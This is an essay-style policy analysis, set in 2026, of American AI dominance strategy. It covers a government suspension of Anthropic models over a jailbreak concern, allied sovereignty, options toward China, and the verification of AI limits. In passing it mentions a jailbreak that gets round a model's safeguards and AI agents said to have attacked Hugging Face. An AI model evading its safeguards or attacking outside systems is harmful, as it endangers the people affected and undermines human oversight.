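On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included its own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

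Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law, and said this order didn't meet that standard.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side explained what technical changes had settled the dispute, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public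 again, but Mythos 5 became available again only to vetted American organizations.

Officials were able to stop an AI company within hours, which may reassure anyone who fears that such a company could seize power. But they acted by private letter and ended the matter with a private agreement, so someone who fears a president would find the episode worrying.

The order came just before a G7 summit and alarmed several of America's closest allies. Canada's leader said it showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American firms, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet British customers lost access too. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode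 raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with European countries investing together in models and chips as they once did in airliners. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't build anything as good as Mythos or Fable. He wanted Europe to secure access by contract, tie it to investment in data centres, and back it with credible threats over trade.

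Röttger has the stronger case in the short run. Mistral, France's leading AI company, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen added that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity to run them. But a company can honour a contract only if its government allows it to. An ally that wants a model nobody can switch off may prefer a downloadable Chinese one, which is the opposite of what advocates of dominance want.

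Allies could share control of American AI or only buy it as a service. Those that share control might hold copies of the model in their own data centres and have a vote on its military use. Amodei's 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies doesn't specify which kind of ally its members would be. The difference matters even if American institutions work perfectly, because those institutions mainly protect Americans, and a Belgian, for example, can't vote an American president out of office.

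Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows that a promise of shared control may not last. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed in Quebec that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that ended nearly all nuclear cooperation. In 1948 Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb. It tested its own bomb in 1952, but full cooperation resumed only in 1958, when Britain had weapons knowledge of its own to share.

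American allies such as the Netherlands and Japan can bargain for shared control now, because the most advanced chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on Japanese materials and equipment. These allies would have much less to bargain with once America had a superintelligence that could help it replace those suppliers.

### What "they lose" would mean for China

Advocates of dominance say much more about winning than about what should happen afterward. Andreessen applied Reagan's "We win, they lose" to AI without explaining what losing would involve for China. Trump's AI Action Plan doesn't describe what China would be like after an American victory either. A defeated China would still have hundreds of nuclear weapons, unless the winner had found a way to destroy or disable them.

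In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Pottinger and Gallagher define victory as China's rulers giving up on prevailing over America and its friends, and the Chinese people finding inspiration to explore ways of governing that don't depend on repression. This amounts to a hope for regime change from within, similar to what happened in the Soviet Union in 1991. But the Soviet collapse left nuclear weapons in four countries, and it took until 1996 to move them all to Russia. Nor did the peaceful American victory settle how Russia would behave a generation later. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons and invaded Ukraine in 2022.

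Forcing regime change would be much more dangerous. A government facing removal has little to lose by using its nuclear weapons, so the attempt would be safe only if American AI could neutralise nearly all of them.

Containment would leave the Chinese government in place but keep it from catching up. If superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, America would have to refuse to sell chips, watch Chinese laboratories indefinitely, and be ready to stop them, because one success there could end its advantage. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy, in which no state rules the others, with hierarchy. China would live under American supervision and have no vote in how America used its advantage.

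A negotiated order is the most promising possibility, and Aschenbrenner's offer of shared benefits and non-interference is its clearest version. But advocates of American dominance cite the repression of Uyghurs and other Chinese citizens as a reason to win, and a promise not to interfere would let that repression continue, perhaps with better AI. The United States could instead demand political change in return for the benefits, but Beijing would then be less likely to agree. Aschenbrenner may be right to put peace first, but a victory on his terms would protect people outside China much more than those inside it.

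### What a plan would need to specify

For an American victory to protect liberal democracy, a plan for dominance would have to settle these matters before anybody had a decisive advantage:

- who may give the AI orders, and which orders it must refuse even from a president or the head of the company that built it
- who outside the project can inspect it, and how they could stop it if they found a secret loyalty or an illegal use
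- what allies would hold that Washington couldn't switch off, such as a copy of the model, the chips to run it or a vote on its military use
- what China would keep and receive, and how it could be sure of getting it
- when any emergency powers would end, and who would decide

Advocates have answered some of this. Amodei would forbid domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and has suggested stronger civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. Aschenbrenner has at least outlined an offer to China. But laws and offers bind a government only while someone else can enforce them. A plan could help by physically dividing control, for example by splitting the keys needed to run the AI between two branches of government or two countries, so that neither could use it alone. That would make the AI slower to use in a crisis, and the people who had raced to build it would have to accept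 the delay.

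## Alternatives to seeking dominance

Dividing control of a superintelligence among several parties would slow its owner down, so people racing to build one might never agree to it. Some critics therefore want America to aim for something other than dominance. Their proposals range from limited cooperation alongside the present competition to a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

### Four strategies

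The least demanding proposal is to keep a lead over China while cooperating on a few dangers that both governments fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is its main advocate in the Trump administration. It also fits Bill Drexel's views, and it is close to what Dario Amodei thought before September 2026. Washington would keep its chip controls, but it would have to tell Beijing about accidents it might rather hide. This takes little trust, since a warning about a runaway AI agent is useful even from a government that lies about other things. The weakness is that the race would continue. A hotline might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, but either country could still build AI it couldn't control.

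Jeffrey Ding, Kyle Chan and Dan Wang care more about getting AI into wide use than about having the best model. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller would add resilience, so that America could withstand a rival's success. Under this approach, Washington would put money and attention into power lines, training, open models and cyber defences, and worry less about whose models scored highest on the latest tests. It wouldn't need China's agreement. But if superintelligence turned out to be decisive, a country with AI in every factory could still be at the mercy of a rival that had it. Voters may also object to the data centres. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that voters from both parties opposed their unfettered growth in the November midterms.

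In a jointly paced slowdown, America and China would agree on how fast frontier models may improve and would check each other's compliance. Amodei has argued for working towards this since September. Washington would have to impose binding limits on its own companies, which it has so far avoided, and let Chinese inspectors verify that it had done so. The plan could fail if either country cheated or if the limits covered the wrong thing. For instance, if the agreement restricted only the size of training runs, companies could keep improving their models through better algorithms.

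The most demanding strategy is a ban on superintelligence. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", as VOA reported. An American law wouldn't stop China, so Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want international monitoring of any site with more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. Katzke and Futerman also want an agreement limited to superintelligence.

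A ban could exempt a single international laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that only this laboratory build the most advanced AI, and that its member countries stop everyone else. The Americans and Chinese would then have no rival project to outrun. But governing the laboratory would raise the same problems of concentrated power as a national project, and its scientists could take home what they needed to start a secret project. Any ban would also have to be enforced against a country that broke it. If sanctions failed, enforcement could mean sabotage, with the same danger of escalation as when rivals threaten each other's data centres.

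### What inspectors could check

The more the US government fears losing to China, the more reliable the checks on China would have to be. Inspectors would probably start by counting chips. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so governments could register each one where it is made, record every sale, and send inspectors to data centres to compare the chips with the records. China would also have to open Huawei's supply chain to inspection, since American records don't cover it.

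Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of it to see whether they produced the saved snapshots. If a cluster had run for a month with no record of what it did, the inspectors would know something was wrong.

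Electricity use provides another check. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, use roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. A power supply of that size is hard to hide from satellites or the grid's records. However, power use is weak evidence of what a data centre is for, because one that serves customers can draw as much as one that trains a forbidden model.

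Every verification method leaves gaps. If a country had two million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 95% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a cluster as big as the largest American ones of 2024. Smugglers allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which suggests that chips can disappear in large numbers. Companies also fear that inspectors would steal their models. Researchers have proposed sealed computers that would test a developer's claim and report only whether it was true, but both governments would have to trust the computers.

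Algorithmic progress makes all of this harder. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 4,400 in three years and 550 in five. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites, eventually including ordinary companies and universities. Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw research into more efficient methods, but a few people can do some of that research with a whiteboard. Limits on chips would make the problem a little less bad by slowing the research, since researchers usually need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale.

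It also makes sites easier to hide. A site with 4,400 H100s would need less than 7 megawatts, which could pass for the demand of a factory. A government could also put the site on a military base that inspectors aren't allowed to enter. Finding it would then depend on spies, defectors and odd clues. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

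Inspectors only have to find a violation before the cheater has won. Suppose inspectors and spies together had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would have a 93% chance of catching a project that needed a year to succeed, but only a 49% chance of catching one that needed three months. Verification is therefore most useful before an intelligence explosion begins, when cheating takes longest to succeed.

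### Missiles and germs

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket factory in Utah, and American inspectors lived beside one at Votkinsk in Russia, where the Americans could X-ray what left the factory. Because the treaty banned the whole class of missile, finding even one would have proved a violation. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty.

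The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its germ weapons programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Inspections might not have helped much, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. AI companies also worry that inspectors would expose their secrets.

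Giant training clusters are expensive, conspicuous and rare, as missiles are, so a limit on them could probably work for some years. Algorithms and small clusters are more like germs, which are easy to hide. A treaty banning all work towards superintelligence would therefore be much harder to verify than one limiting the biggest training runs.

### What happened in 2026

On 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included senior executives. Their central request, quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated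 AI development". The signers wanted the ability to slow down in case it became necessary, so CNN's headline overstates their request. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought they were right to ask early, because governments that wait until they need such tools will have to use much worse ones (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

OpenAI endorsed the idea. Sam Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

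Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. It sets out three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each AI company.
2. Companies in democracies coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate globally, including with China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second step is harder because, as Amodei writes in a passage Qian quotes, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If America is six months ahead, its companies can spend a total of six months on safety, after which they must speed up or let China pass them. Any longer slowdown depends on the third step.

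Neither government wanted to slow AI development. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that at a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for developing countries, both of which would spread the technology faster.

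The two countries were still willing to talk, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they had just held their first AI dialogue. After the summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which match closely except that Washington wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

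Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries. More than six weeks after the summit, he still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

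Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China's state news agency said Xi had asked Trump to work with him to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese account of their meeting said there would be more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

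The next day Bessent told CNBC about a further understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes and that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to approve every strike. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described covers far more than that agreement but is much vaguer.

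Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi, "the two of us", would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. This seems to contradict what he said at APEC the day before, although he may prefer a deal between two leaders to rules written by many countries. KJZZ reported that nobody had said what the guardrails would be or when talks on them would begin.

Washington's tone stayed fairly mild into December. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that America was seeking "strategic stability", not the "strangulation of China" or regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These aims are much more limited than Pottinger and Gallagher's idea of victory, but he still insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region.

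Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Britain then takes over the G20's presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to have a pact on AI safety ready for the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico article, says Burnham will need both America and China to agree, and that few people know what the pact would contain.

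### If China cheats

Opponents of an agreement say that China would break it. They can point to the agreement Xi and President Obama made in September 2015 that neither government would steal companies' trade secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Beijing also has reason to distrust America, which left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

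How much cheating would matter depends on what the agreement covers. If China broke an agreement to report accidents, America would be no worse off than it is without one. During a short joint slowdown, America's lead would give it some protection while it looked for cheating. A ban on superintelligence would offer much less protection, because one hidden success could be decisive and nobody has shown that inspectors could find a small secret site.

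The understanding on military AI is also easy to break. An outsider can't see whether a person or a program chose a target, and an army could change the software in minutes. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both armies have a reason to cheat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. He agreed with the understanding's aim but thought both sides still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. The two sides could sensibly use the dialogue to work those out together, which wouldn't require them to trust each other.

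### If China uses the talks to catch up

This objection is partly right, since Beijing does hope that good relations with Trump will loosen the controls on chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that China needed to stop the spiral of new restrictions.

By early December, however, China hadn't got what it wanted. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its controls, and TechRadar reports that new rules also cover renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. After the summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. By then the talks had produced, in writing, a dialogue and a promised incident channel. Two other understandings existed only in American officials' remarks. None of these limited what either country could build or gave China any chips.

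Sharing testing methods could help China a little, since better measurement helps a developer improve its models. But it would also help Chinese companies find dangerous flaws in free models that people around the world, including Americans, download.

Qian argues that a slowdown in AI development wouldn't let China turn its electricity or its talent into a lead. This is persuasive for a pause of a few months. Over several years, though, Huawei would make more and better chips, so a long slowdown would probably help the country that was behind unless the agreement also limited chips.

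### Bargaining from strength

Many advocates of dominance, including Aschenbrenner, are open to cooperation with China but think America should become dominant first, because they expect China to make concessions only to a country it can't hope to beat. Bessent has a milder version, in which American laboratories keep their lead while the two governments talk.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence for this view. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up their medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union, which had hundreds in place while America had none, refused. NATO began deploying American missiles in Europe in November 1983. The Soviets walked out of the talks, returned in 1985, and in 1987 accepted roughly what Reagan had first proposed. Gorbachev's arrival helped a great deal, but the Soviets would have had little reason to give up their missiles if America had none to give up in return.

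Yet Reagan was strong without being dominant, since the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. America was dominant in nuclear weapons in 1946, but its plan for international control failed that year. The Soviet Union did not want to accept limits that would have left America as the only country that had built a bomb. The superpowers signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China may similarly prefer to wait if an agreement would keep it permanently in second place.

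America is also already strong. If its present lead isn't enough to start serious bargaining, advocates of dominance ought to say what lead would be. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against controlling the speed of AI.

Reagan's missiles were useful because he was willing to give them up, and America destroyed all 846 missiles the treaty covered. The closest equivalent in AI would be to offer China more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that used them. Colby has said that America is open to "a deal of some kind", but by early December Washington hadn't said publicly what it would trade for limits on AI.
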